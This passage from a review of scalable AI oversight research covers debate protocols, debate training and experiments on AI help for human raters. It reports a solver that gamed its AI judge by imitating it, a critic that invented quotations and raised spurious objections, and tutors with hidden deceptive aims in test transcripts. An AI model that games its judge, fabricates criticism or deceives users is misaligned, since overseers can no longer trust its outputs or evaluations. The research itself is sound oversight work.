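Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, reduce the work the honest debater must do. The original theory assumed that an honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. In their version, the honest debater can win with a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many.

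In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a more direct reply, called prover-estimator debate. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover can then dispute the probability of one smaller claim, and the debaters repeat the process on that claim.

The estimator can cast doubt on a long argument without finding the flaw. If each of 100 independent steps has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that they are all right is

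0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

At 99.9% per step, however, the chance is about 90%. A difference of less than one percentage point per step, which might be impossible to detect, reverses the verdict. The method's guarantee therefore covers only questions stable enough that small errors in the probabilities don't change the answer.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a simpler procedure for the same class of stable questions. Its guarantee is also stronger, because honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is a debater's best choice whatever the opponent does.

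These proofs are about idealised debaters, and trained models may not behave as the theory assumes. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the prover-estimator game on questions about long texts. They matched the rewards carefully to the theory, but still describe the result as a case of misaligned incentives.

### Using debate in training

Debate was originally proposed as a way to train models, and researchers have begun to test this with AI judges. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), models practised debating against copies of themselves. This training made judges about four percentage points more accurate, while similar training for consultants, which argue without an opponent, produced no similar gain.

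In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can stop a model from learning to fool its judge. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge replaces human raters. Reward hacking means earning more reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better. Wen and colleagues suspected that models trained on human approval were doing this.

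The researchers trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family to solve competition mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, that did not change during training. In the ordinary version, the solver earned reward whenever the judge accepted its solution. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned reward whenever the judge rejected the solution. In both versions, the researchers used the right answers only to measure accuracy. For comparison, they trained another model directly on the right answers.

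| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Right answers | 77.3% |

The critic raised peak accuracy by only about two points, but it had a larger effect in keeping accuracy close to that peak as training went on. Without a critic, accuracy fell while the judge's approval kept rising. The solver learned to insert comments that imitated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every solution. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the solver did not learn to imitate the judge. Stable accuracy matters because a developer who doesn't have the right answers cannot tell when to stop training.

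The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words, though they think debate training probably teaches critics to fool the judge by default. The limit also prevents a critic from fully explaining a subtle error.

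Under one version of its instructions, the critic was supposed to confirm correct solutions, but by the end of training it rarely did, because it earned reward only when the judge rejected a solution. It often pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable but had not helped the normal judge.

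Kenton and colleagues also describe a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems, in which solutions became more accurate even as the critic learned to win with spurious objections. A developer who wants only good solutions might accept this, but an overseer who reads the critiques to decide which solutions to trust could not.

Showing the judge two rival solutions and asking for the better one did not help. The solver learned to exploit that judge faster than it learned to exploit a judge shown one solution at a time. The successful runs added a critic to look for faults in a particular solution.

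The benefit may not extend to the questions for which developers most want debate, because the problems tested have definite answers, and an objection to a calculation is easier to check than an objection to a policy recommendation. Persuading a judge of the truth was also difficult. In a separate test, a critic learned to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well when it received the right answers as feedback, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge.

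## Experiments with people who rate AI output

Several research groups have tried different kinds of AI help for people who rate AI output, usually with an AI that is more accurate than the raters. The labels people produce with help then have to be better than the ones the AI would have produced alone, not just better than the ones people produce without help.

### Why people add least to a stronger AI

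*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that each measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages, expressed in standard deviations.

| Comparison | *g* |
|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
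| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI help made people better at these tasks, but on average they still did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The gap was largest when the AI was better.

In one experiment, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so people must have been better at spotting its mistakes about birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves over the AI. That would explain the difference, but they did not test it directly.

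People can still gain a lot from a stronger AI. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, people improved more over working alone when the AI was better than they were. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes people reviewing court judgments against defendants who had not responded. The AI did better than unaided people on every legal requirement. People with its help caught most of its wrong recommendations, and they gained more from the right ones than they lost by following the wrong ones they missed.

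The review found no significant effect of explanations or confidence scores. A follow-up by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI, which AI agents found, screened and read. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). This time, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people alone. That is weak evidence that explanations help people judge, because an explanation that persuades people to accept a more accurate AI's answers would also raise their scores. The analysis also compared different experiments, so other differences between them could account for the larger gains.

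Gains were also larger in experiments where people and the AI handled different parts of the work. A company that needs labels could, for example, give people only the items they are likely to label better than the AI.

### Sending uncertain items to people

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users, and used the majority view of three trained fact-checkers as the truth about each one. They then built an AI fact-checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which works through a sentence in five steps:

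1. It splits the sentence into separate claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence about each claim.
3. It copies out the most relevant quotations word for word.
4. It explains what the quotations imply about each claim.
5. It gives a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence.

The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and kept the runs that followed the required format, an average of about 33 per sentence. They used the most common verdict as the AI's answer and the share of runs with that verdict as its confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 runs produced the verdict "accurate", the AI's answer was "accurate" with a confidence of 61%.

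For the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the researchers replaced the AI's answer with the majority vote of several online workers, who had no special skill in fact-checking.

| Who rated | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 uncertain ones |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| People on the uncertain sentences, AI on the rest | 89.3% | 71.3% |

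Routing by confidence produced complementarity, since the combination was more accurate than either people or the AI alone. The gain was small because people took over only 15% of the sentences. They were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on those, which added about 1.6 points to overall accuracy.

The method depends on the AI having low confidence when it is wrong. By these figures, the AI made about 236 mistakes, and roughly 125 of them were on sentences it was confident about, which no person would see. Even perfect raters could therefore have raised the overall score to only about 93.5%. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new sentences, although a range of other thresholds also worked.

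### What to show the raters

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the uncertain sentences, even though it was less accurate on them than people were. They used ten groups of about 72 raters each. Nine groups each saw a different selection from the AI's output, and the tenth got no help.

The table gives the main results. "No clear change" means no statistically significant difference from raters without help.

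| What raters saw | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence and reasoning, no verdict | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict alone | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
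| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% (estimate) |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | No clear change | 84% | Worse |
| Debate display | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The paper also gives an overall score of 69.3% without help, but its separate figures for right and wrong AI answers imply 67.3%. The 45% estimate comes from the same kind of calculation.

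Evidence, meaning the quotations that the AI had selected with links to their sources, was the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. Raters who saw it did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the AI may find useful sources even when it draws the wrong conclusion from them. A rater who sees only the sources can then reach a different conclusion.

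Raters who saw both the AI's reasoning and its verdict clearly relied on the AI too much. They were right on fewer than half of the sentences that the AI got wrong, while raters without help were right on more than 60% of them. Other groups saw only the verdict or only the reasoning, and neither did significant harm alone. This suggests that a verdict misleads people more when reasoning comes with it. However, both of these groups scored somewhat lower on the AI's mistakes than raters without help, and a larger experiment might have found that each does some harm.

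The case for showing evidence is also less certain than the table suggests. If nine kinds of help all had no effect, and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a one in five chance that at least one of them would appear to change accuracy as clearly as evidence did. Evidence did significantly better than the debate display and the verdict with confidence, but not significantly better than the other kinds of help. Some further support comes from experiments by Kim and colleagues, who showed people sources, and by Irons and colleagues, who showed them paragraphs from an article.

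The debate display showed two complete outputs side by side, one arguing for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". Raters who saw it did about as well as raters without help, whether or not the AI's own verdict was right. They may have ignored the display, which contained twice as much text as any other. The researchers had not trained the AI to argue for both sides, and neither side could reply to the other, so the experiment is a poor test of the longer debates in the previous section.

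All the displays made raters slower. Search results slowed them the most, probably because they had the most to read, and evidence also added a lot of time. A company would have to decide whether a six-point gain in accuracy on one sentence in seven is worth the extra wages.

Paying raters for accuracy did not solve over-reliance. Some raters could earn a bonus that doubled their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Among raters without AI help, those offered the bonus rated 67% of the sentences that the AI got wrong correctly, compared with 61% for those not offered it. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts over-relied on them as much with the bonus as without it. A bonus did reduce over-reliance in a maze task used by Vasconcelos and colleagues, but there anyone who looked carefully could see the AI's errors.

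### When raters get better

Jain and colleagues next showed evidence to a larger group and took a majority vote. The vote was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences and raised accuracy over all 1,918 sentences to 91.3%, two percentage points higher than routing without AI help. But many of these raters had taken part before, while the raters without help were new to the task. Practice could explain some or all of the difference.

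A later wave of experiments makes this more likely. By then, raters without AI help had become much better at the task, and evidence no longer helped them:

| Help on uncertain sentences | Overall accuracy with routing, later wave |
|---|---|
| None | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

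On the uncertain sentences, individual raters in this wave were right 74.1% of the time without help. Those who saw the AI's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, were right significantly less often, at 70.0%, even though the confidence shown was low (62% or less). The AI was right on about 60% of these sentences, so raters who moved towards its verdicts could expect to do worse.

Jain and colleagues conclude that designers have to keep changing the help they give raters as the raters improve. The experiment doesn't show exactly why they improved. They had practised on this and other fact-checking tasks, but weaker raters may also have dropped out. Either way, a format that helps newly hired raters could be useless or harmful at the same company a few months later.

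### Tasks other than fact-checking

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested routing on a wider range of questions, in a project that Jain directed. The questions included graduate-level science, puzzles, long stories, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. The AI was GPT-5-mini. About 420 people answered the questions and could search the web.

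The AI was right on 68.9% of the test questions and the majority vote of human raters on 49.9%. Routing raised the combined score to only 69.3%, a gain that could easily be due to chance. One reason is that the AI was wrong and the human majority right on just 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing would have reached only about 78%.

The AI's confidence also identified those questions poorly. On the deception transcripts, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. In one set of transcripts, the AI was wrong about 40% of the time while its confidence stayed high. This is a serious problem for oversight because people would not see the cases of deception that the AI had missed.

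People and the AI tended to miss different things. In transcripts of AI tutors with a hidden aim, people noticed when a tutor was trying to get someone's email address, whereas the AI noticed suspicious links. Xu and colleagues suggest routing cases by the type of problem instead. But they found this pattern by reading the results afterwards, and there were few such disagreements.

#### Showing the two likeliest answers

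Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on questions where the AI was least confident. In one, people saw the AI's two likeliest answers with a short explanation of each. In the other, the AI split the question into parts, answered them, and asked people for help with the parts it was unsure of. It then combined everything into a final answer.

| Help | All 122 questions | AI right (46) | AI wrong (76) |
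|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two likeliest answers | 38.3% | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Question split into parts | 26.3% | 35.8% | 20.5% |

The AI alone scored 37.7% on these questions. People who saw its two most likely answers scored slightly higher than the AI and ten points higher than people without help. The gain was significant on questions the AI got right but not on those it got wrong. When Xu and colleagues took a majority vote among raters, the overall gain shrank to about three points (35.2% to 38.5%).

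Xu and colleagues interpret the results as over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, people still adopted one of its two suggestions 61% of the time, and were then right less often than people who rejected both. But people who saw the two suggestions did no worse on the AI's mistakes than people without help, and may have done a little better. Jain and colleagues defined over-reliance by comparing raters with and without help. By that definition, these people didn't over-rely on the AI, though its help did little for them where they most needed it.

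Showing people a second answer helps only if they seriously consider it. On some of the puzzles and science questions, the AI's second suggestion was right, but people seem to have fixed on the first. This is the problem Miller expected recommendations to cause, and it suggests that a ranked list can work much like a single recommendation. Showing the same two answers in random order could test this.

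#### Splitting questions into parts

Splitting questions didn't improve accuracy overall, but it seems to have suited some tasks better than others. It worked fairly well for questions that required looking up several facts, where the majority vote was right on 11 of 20 with this help, compared with 9 without help and 6 for the AI alone. It also worked well for questions about long stories, but the AI answered almost all of the parts itself, so this was hardly a success for human oversight.

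On the deception transcripts, the method failed on all 17 questions, while people without help got nine of them right. In one transcript, an AI tutor gave gardening advice while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The AI that prepared the task split the conversation into ten questions about subjects such as weeds and keeping cats away, none of them about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Excluding the deception transcripts, people did about equally well with the help (36 right out of 105) and without it (34).

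Xu and colleagues propose instructing the AI to include questions about the assistant's behaviour, which might fix this particular failure. But an AI that divides up the work also determines what people look at, much as an AI that selects evidence does. If its questions leave out the important one, raters can answer them all correctly and still approve a deceptive assistant.

### Questioning the AI and researching its answers

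Raters could also choose what to ask the AI. Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who talked with a chatbot answered hard questions better than either people or the chatbot alone. They thought this was partly because people cross-examined the chatbot. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found a possible simpler explanation.

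On multiple-choice questions of general knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent a chatbot an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. People were most accurate when they sent no messages. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered a question themselves if they knew the answer, and otherwise accepted what the chatbot told them.

That strategy can score higher than either the person or the chatbot alone, without anyone judging the chatbot's answers. Suppose a person knows 40 answers out of 100 and guesses the rest from four options. Alone, they would score about 55. If the chatbot is right on 60% of questions, whether or not the person knows the answer, the two together score 40 plus 36, or 76. If the chatbot improves to 95%, they score 97, only two points more than the chatbot alone. All the remaining mistakes are on questions where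 the person accepts the chatbot's answer.

The reanalysis does not prove that people followed this strategy. People probably send more messages when a question is hard, and they would get more of the hard questions wrong whatever strategy they used. The pattern also did not appear on questions about long stories. People didn't have time to read these stories in full, so they could rarely answer the questions from their own knowledge.

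#### Arguments for both answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary experiment with questions that few people could answer unaided. Each of the 192 participants had four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban (an artificial language), each with two possible answers. Participants could consult GPT-3.5, which had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly. Half of the participants first read an AI-written argument for each answer, as in a one-turn debate.

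Participants who saw the arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that was not significant. The AI alone scored 75%. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the paper, reports that people who saw both arguments did better when the AI was wrong and generally moved less towards its answer. The researchers had not planned to compare accuracy on the AI's mistakes. Si and colleagues similarly found that two-sided explanations helped people most when the AI was wrong.

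People who saw arguments for both sides were no less accurate, but the probabilities they gave were further from the truth. The Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without them.

The conversations show how raters can sometimes catch mistakes by an AI that knows more than they do. Participants gave the right answer to 72 of the 192 questions that the AI had got wrong. In 40 of those cases, they led the chatbot to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from what it told them, or both. In another 20, the chatbot supported the right answer in the conversation, so participants could succeed without finding a mistake.

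#### Online research

For the main study, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and better sources. They hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions on similar topics over several weeks. Participants first gave their own view, then saw GPT-4's answer and argument, and finally spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that GPT-4 was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions.

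Half of the participants also received six research questions from GPT-4 that were meant to help them check its answer. The questions made no significant difference. People who received them were right 73% of the time and people who didn't were right 74% of the time, which is about as well as both groups would have done by accepting every answer. In the first of the study's two rounds, the group with the questions did slightly but significantly worse.

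Participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. One wrote that nothing they found "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", and concluded that it must be correct.

Whether that conclusion is reasonable depends on how likely the person was to find a contradiction. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research never appears to contradict a right answer. An expert who would find the problem in 80% of wrong answers, but finds nothing this time, should become about 94% sure. A beginner who would find it in only 10% of wrong answers should become just 77% sure. In both cases the calculation is

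P(right, given no contradiction) = 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × share of errors missed).

The participants were mostly in the same position as beginners. Domain experts reviewed the research questions for GPT-4's wrong answers and judged only 39% of the questions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Many of the questions would also have taken a long time to research properly.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what people already believe. That is plausible, but a lack of expertise could have produced a similar result. Everyone saw the AI's answer before starting their research, so the study doesn't show whether people who researched the question first would have found more of the errors.

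Recchia and colleagues' results are a reason not to rely on sources alone. Their participants could search the whole web, but had to work out for themselves which legal rule or medical fact mattered, and already knew what the AI had concluded. Raters in Jain and colleagues' experiment benefited from short quotations about a single sentence, which they read without seeing the AI's verdict.

Recchia and colleagues' control group was also harder to outperform than one given ordinary consultancy, because GPT-4 defended the answer it thought was right. The researchers knew of no published experiment in which a method for helping human judges had outperformed this kind of advice from a leading model.

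### AI-written critiques

An AI can also tell raters what is wrong with an answer. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries, and the criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, applied the idea to code with a model called CriticGPT.

Jain and colleagues summarise the later result as mixed. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. This matches the general pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found when the AI was stronger than the people. McAleese and colleagues also described a trade-off between finding more problems and inventing fewer. People may still be useful for removing the invented problems, if they can recognise them.

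A rater who couldn't check the answer might also struggle to check an invented criticism of it. The critic in Kenton and colleagues' study made such criticisms when its judge was weak.

*ExCritique* (2026) describes a tool that helps people do more of the criticism themselves. Its visual displays help them look through large numbers of AI-written explanations and their automatic quality scores. In a short, timed task, people found more faulty explanations with it than with a simpler tool. The experiment did not test AI-written critiques.

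A small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) suggests a different risk, that sharing an AI-written critique could make people's ratings more alike. Four people who had read the same AI critique of a research paper scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. One paper is not enough to establish a pattern, and nobody knows which scores were more accurate. But if a shared critique does have this effect, a company that collects four ratings may learn little more than the AI's opinion.

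## Tests of what people can do once the AI's help is removed

Jain and colleagues' raters became better fact-checkers with practice, but the experiment could not show whether the AI's help had contributed. To find out what people learn from such help, researchers have to test them without it. One rater may mark the Curie sentence false because the AI labelled it false, and another because they have learned to check the field of each prize. Both judgements are correct, so researchers can tell the two raters apart only by giving them a new sentence without the AI. This makes unaided testing the most direct measure of independent understanding.

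In the usual experiment, people do the task alone, practise it with the AI's help, and then do new items of the same kind alone. Since practice by itself can improve performance, researchers also need a comparison group that practises without the AI.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a protocol for such experiments, distinguishes the effect of past AI help on later unaided performance from the benefit of having the AI available then. Suppose people who practised with an AI later score 60% alone and 85% with it, while people who practised without it score 65% alone. Practising with the AI lowered the first group's unaided score by five points. That group scores 25 points lower without the AI than with it, but mostly because they no longer have a useful tool, not because they have lost skill.

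### Explanations without a recommendation

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, ran three experiments in which people chose which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. For each of eight facts, participants answered one question alone, a second under one of three practice conditions, and a third alone.

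The simulated AI was always right, although participants were told only that it was right most of the time. Two comparison conditions had no AI. After answering, participants in one learned only whether they were right, while those in the other also learned the relevant fact.

Gajos and Mamykina measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that people achieved between the first and third questions. Going from 50% to 75% correct, for example, counts as 0.5.

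| AI help during practice | Learning with the AI | Learning from "right" or "wrong" alone | Learning from that and the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation without a recommendation | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three kinds of AI help improved people's answers during practice, but only the explanation without a recommendation taught them more than being told whether their answers were right or wrong. People who read that avocados are high in fat still had to work out which meal this favoured, while people given a recommendation did not.

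Separate experiments tested the three kinds of AI help, and participants were mainly unpaid volunteers in the first and mainly paid workers in the third. But a replication of the third with only volunteers found the same pattern, so the difference in recruitment probably doesn't explain the result.

Answering first reduced over-reliance in the 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, but it produced no measurable learning in Gajos and Mamykina's experiment. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that answering first may make people think harder about what they already know, and trust it more, without making them combine it with what the AI tells them. People did learn when they received the same fact as feedback after their answer. Perhaps they paid more attention to a correction than to optional advice, or hesitated to learn from an AI that might be wrong.

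People with a higher need for cognition learned more from explanations alone (0.388 against 0.255). The experiments do not show what happens when the explanation is false. If people absorb more from an explanation that they have to work with, they might also absorb more of its errors. A rater who reads that Curie's 1911 prize was in physics, when it was in chemistry, and works out the verdict from that could repeat the mistake when judging the next sentence about her.

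*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) proposes that people learn to judge claims mainly through the checks they make themselves. Suppose an AI says there isn't enough evidence that a sports drink helps adults who rarely exercise, because the only trial studied trained athletes. A person asked for a verdict can copy the AI's, but to say which change to the trial would alter that verdict, they have to notice who took part.

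On this theory, a more reliable AI can teach people less, because they stop checking it. Trattner models the reliability that a person perceives as

(*κρ* + *m*) / (*κ* + *n*),

where *ρ* is the reliability they were told to expect, *κ* is how many observed verdicts that statement is worth to them, and *m* is the number of right verdicts among the *n* they have seen. If people hear that an AI is right 80% of the time, give this the weight of ten verdicts, and then see 20 right verdicts in a row, their estimate rises to 28 out of 30, or 93%. The theory applies when people receive a correct explanation from another source after every answer. So far, Trattner has explored it only in simulations.

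### Explaining a likely mistake

People can still learn when an AI gives them a recommendation if the explanation addresses what they would otherwise have got wrong. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) built a system that predicts a person's answer and explains why the AI's choice is better.

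The task was to choose exercise for fictional people. Natalie, for example, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she enjoys indoor and group activities. The AI recommends pilates, but many people would choose resistance training. A one-sided explanation lists everything in favour of pilates, including that it is gentle and usually done in groups. The contrastive explanation compares pilates with resistance training, which may build muscle better but does less for flexibility.

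The system produces this explanation in four steps:

1. A model based on an exercise expert's rankings scores each exercise for the person. It considers intensity, goals and preferences, and the best score normally becomes the AI's recommendation.
2. A second model, trained on the unaided choices of crowd workers, predicts the wrong answer that people are most likely to give.
3. The system compares the two exercises feature by feature, using the expert's weights.
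4. GPT-4 turns the differences into prose and adds any common knowledge the reader needs, such as that cardio exercise helps with weight loss.

With invented numbers, the third step for Natalie might look like this:

| Feature | Expert's weight | Pilates | Resistance training | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | 3 | 1 | 0 | +3 |
| Muscle | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Indoors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

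The explanation covers flexibility and muscle, where the exercises differ, and doesn't mention that both take place indoors. The system uses one model of the average person, so it doesn't need a first answer from Natalie's adviser, but it will sometimes correct a mistake the adviser wasn't going to make.

In the experiment, 628 crowd workers chose among seven exercises. They did five cases alone, 14 under one of five conditions, and five more alone. The AI was right on ten of the 14. These are the main results, with the final column adjusted for people's scores on the first five cases:

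| Help during practice | Correct during practice | Accepted wrong suggestions | Correct alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | – | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a predicted answer | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Own answer first, then a contrast with it | 57% | 59% | 43% |

People who received explanations that drew a contrast with a predicted answer were later significantly more accurate on their own than people who received one-sided explanations, by eight percentage points. This gain is modest, at less than half a question out of five. Accuracy during practice did not differ significantly between the two groups, so people gained skill without losing the AI's immediate benefit. People who received one-sided explanations did not do significantly better afterwards than those who had no AI.

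In another group, the explanation contrasted the AI's choice with a random exercise, and people scored 41% afterwards. Scores were six points higher when the contrast was with a predicted answer, but this difference narrowly missed significance, so the experiment only suggests that the prediction itself matters. Using predicted answers also did not lead to clearly higher scores than using people's own answers, but people who answered first felt less competent and less free to choose.

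Buçinca and colleagues excluded people who scored below 20% from the groups with AI but not from the group that worked alone. This may make every kind of AI help look more effective than it was, though it should matter less for comparisons between kinds of explanation.

The contrast did not reduce over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, the system recommended the mistake laypeople were most likely to make and compared it with an even less suitable answer. Both options on the screen were therefore wrong, unlike in most of the experiments with competing explanations. Some people would have made the same mistakes unaided, but people with AI help were right in only 14% of these cases, compared with 29% for people without it.

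Actively open-minded thinking, a tendency to weigh evidence against one's own beliefs, made a significant difference to what people learned from these contrasts, but need for cognition did not. After seeing contrasts with a predicted answer, people high in actively open-minded thinking scored 52% without the AI's help, and people low in it scored 42%.

### Four weeks of talking to a chatbot about the news

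The experiments on meals and exercise each took a single session. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for four weeks. In sessions at the start, after two weeks and after four, participants judged whether news headlines and their pictures were real or AI-made. They then discussed the same items with a GPT-4o chatbot, which could search the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer. Finally, they judged new items alone. While preparing the study, the researchers removed all the items that the chatbot misjudged.

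The conversations raised accuracy on the discussed items by about 21 percentage points on average, and people whose first answer was wrong changed it in 81% of conversations. But people showed no sign of getting better at spotting fakes on their own. Between week zero and week four, unaided accuracy fell by 6.8 points at the start of a session, which was not statistically significant, and by a significant 15.3 points at the end of a session.

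The larger drop came almost entirely from people accepting more fakes as real. They did not become better at recognising real news, so a growing willingness to answer "real" does not fully explain the drop. The decline is still weak evidence that the chatbot damaged their skills. The study had no group that judged the news for four weeks without AI, so harder fakes or waning interest could have caused the decline. Fatigue could also have caused it, since the drop was larger after the conversations than before them, and the later sessions ended with six items instead of four. It is safer to conclude that the conversations built no lasting ability.

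Rani and colleagues also looked at how the chatbot talked. A language model labelled the style of the conversations, and the researchers correlated each style with accuracy on fake news:

| What the chatbot did | Correlation with accuracy during the conversation | Correlation with accuracy alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Asked guiding questions | −0.18 | +0.29 |
| Pointed out flaws in the image | +0.23 | +0.18 |
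| Asked how confident the person was | −0.11 | −0.42 |
| Played devil's advocate | −0.56 | −0.24 |

The styles were not randomly assigned, and a chatbot adapts to the person it is talking to, so the results don't establish that guiding questions slow people down at first and teach them something in the process. Someone who already reasons well about images may give answers that invite further questions, while someone who is struggling may prompt the chatbot to ask how sure they are. Guiding questions correlated most strongly (+0.46) with accuracy *before* the conversations. Earlier sessions could have contributed to that correlation, but it would also be expected if better judges attracted more questions.

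The link between guiding questions and later accuracy could also be due to chance. The correlations rest on only 48 cases, and this one barely reached significance (p = 0.047). With about 20 styles to test, roughly one such result would be expected even if none of them mattered. An experiment could settle the question by assigning some people a chatbot that asks guiding questions and others one that tells them the answer.

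### When a chatbot supplies the answers

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) included the comparison group that the news study lacked. Its three randomised experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension, involved 1,222 people. Some participants practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar. GPT-5 already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

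| Experiment | Correct alone, after AI | Correct alone, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had practised with the AI did significantly worse in all three experiments. They also skipped more problems, and this difference was significant in the first and third experiments, which suggests that some had become less willing to try. The first experiment exaggerates the loss because the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, and weak participants could reach three by copying from the AI. The second experiment screened people with an unaided pre-test instead, and the gap shrank from 17 points to six.

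In the second experiment, 61% of those with the AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. They later scored 65%, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. People chose how to use the AI, so this gap may not be due to the hints. Those who said they hadn't used it scored 89%, 12 points more than the comparison group, although both had practised without AI help. That difference presumably reflects the kind of person who declines help, and it is as large as the gap between the answer-seekers and the comparison group. There was no significant difference between these groups on the pre-test, but it had only three easy problems.

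*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) similarly reports that people who requested help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone. An experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which Trattner describes, provides better evidence for hints. School students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did worse on a later exam than students who practised without one. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss.

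Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after about ten minutes of practice, and pay did not depend on the answers. Their results show that help can leave people worse off right away, but they don't show whether the effect lasts. The results also apply more to answers on demand than to explanations, and a person who only wanted the answer could ignore any reasoning that came with it.

### Feeling that one understands

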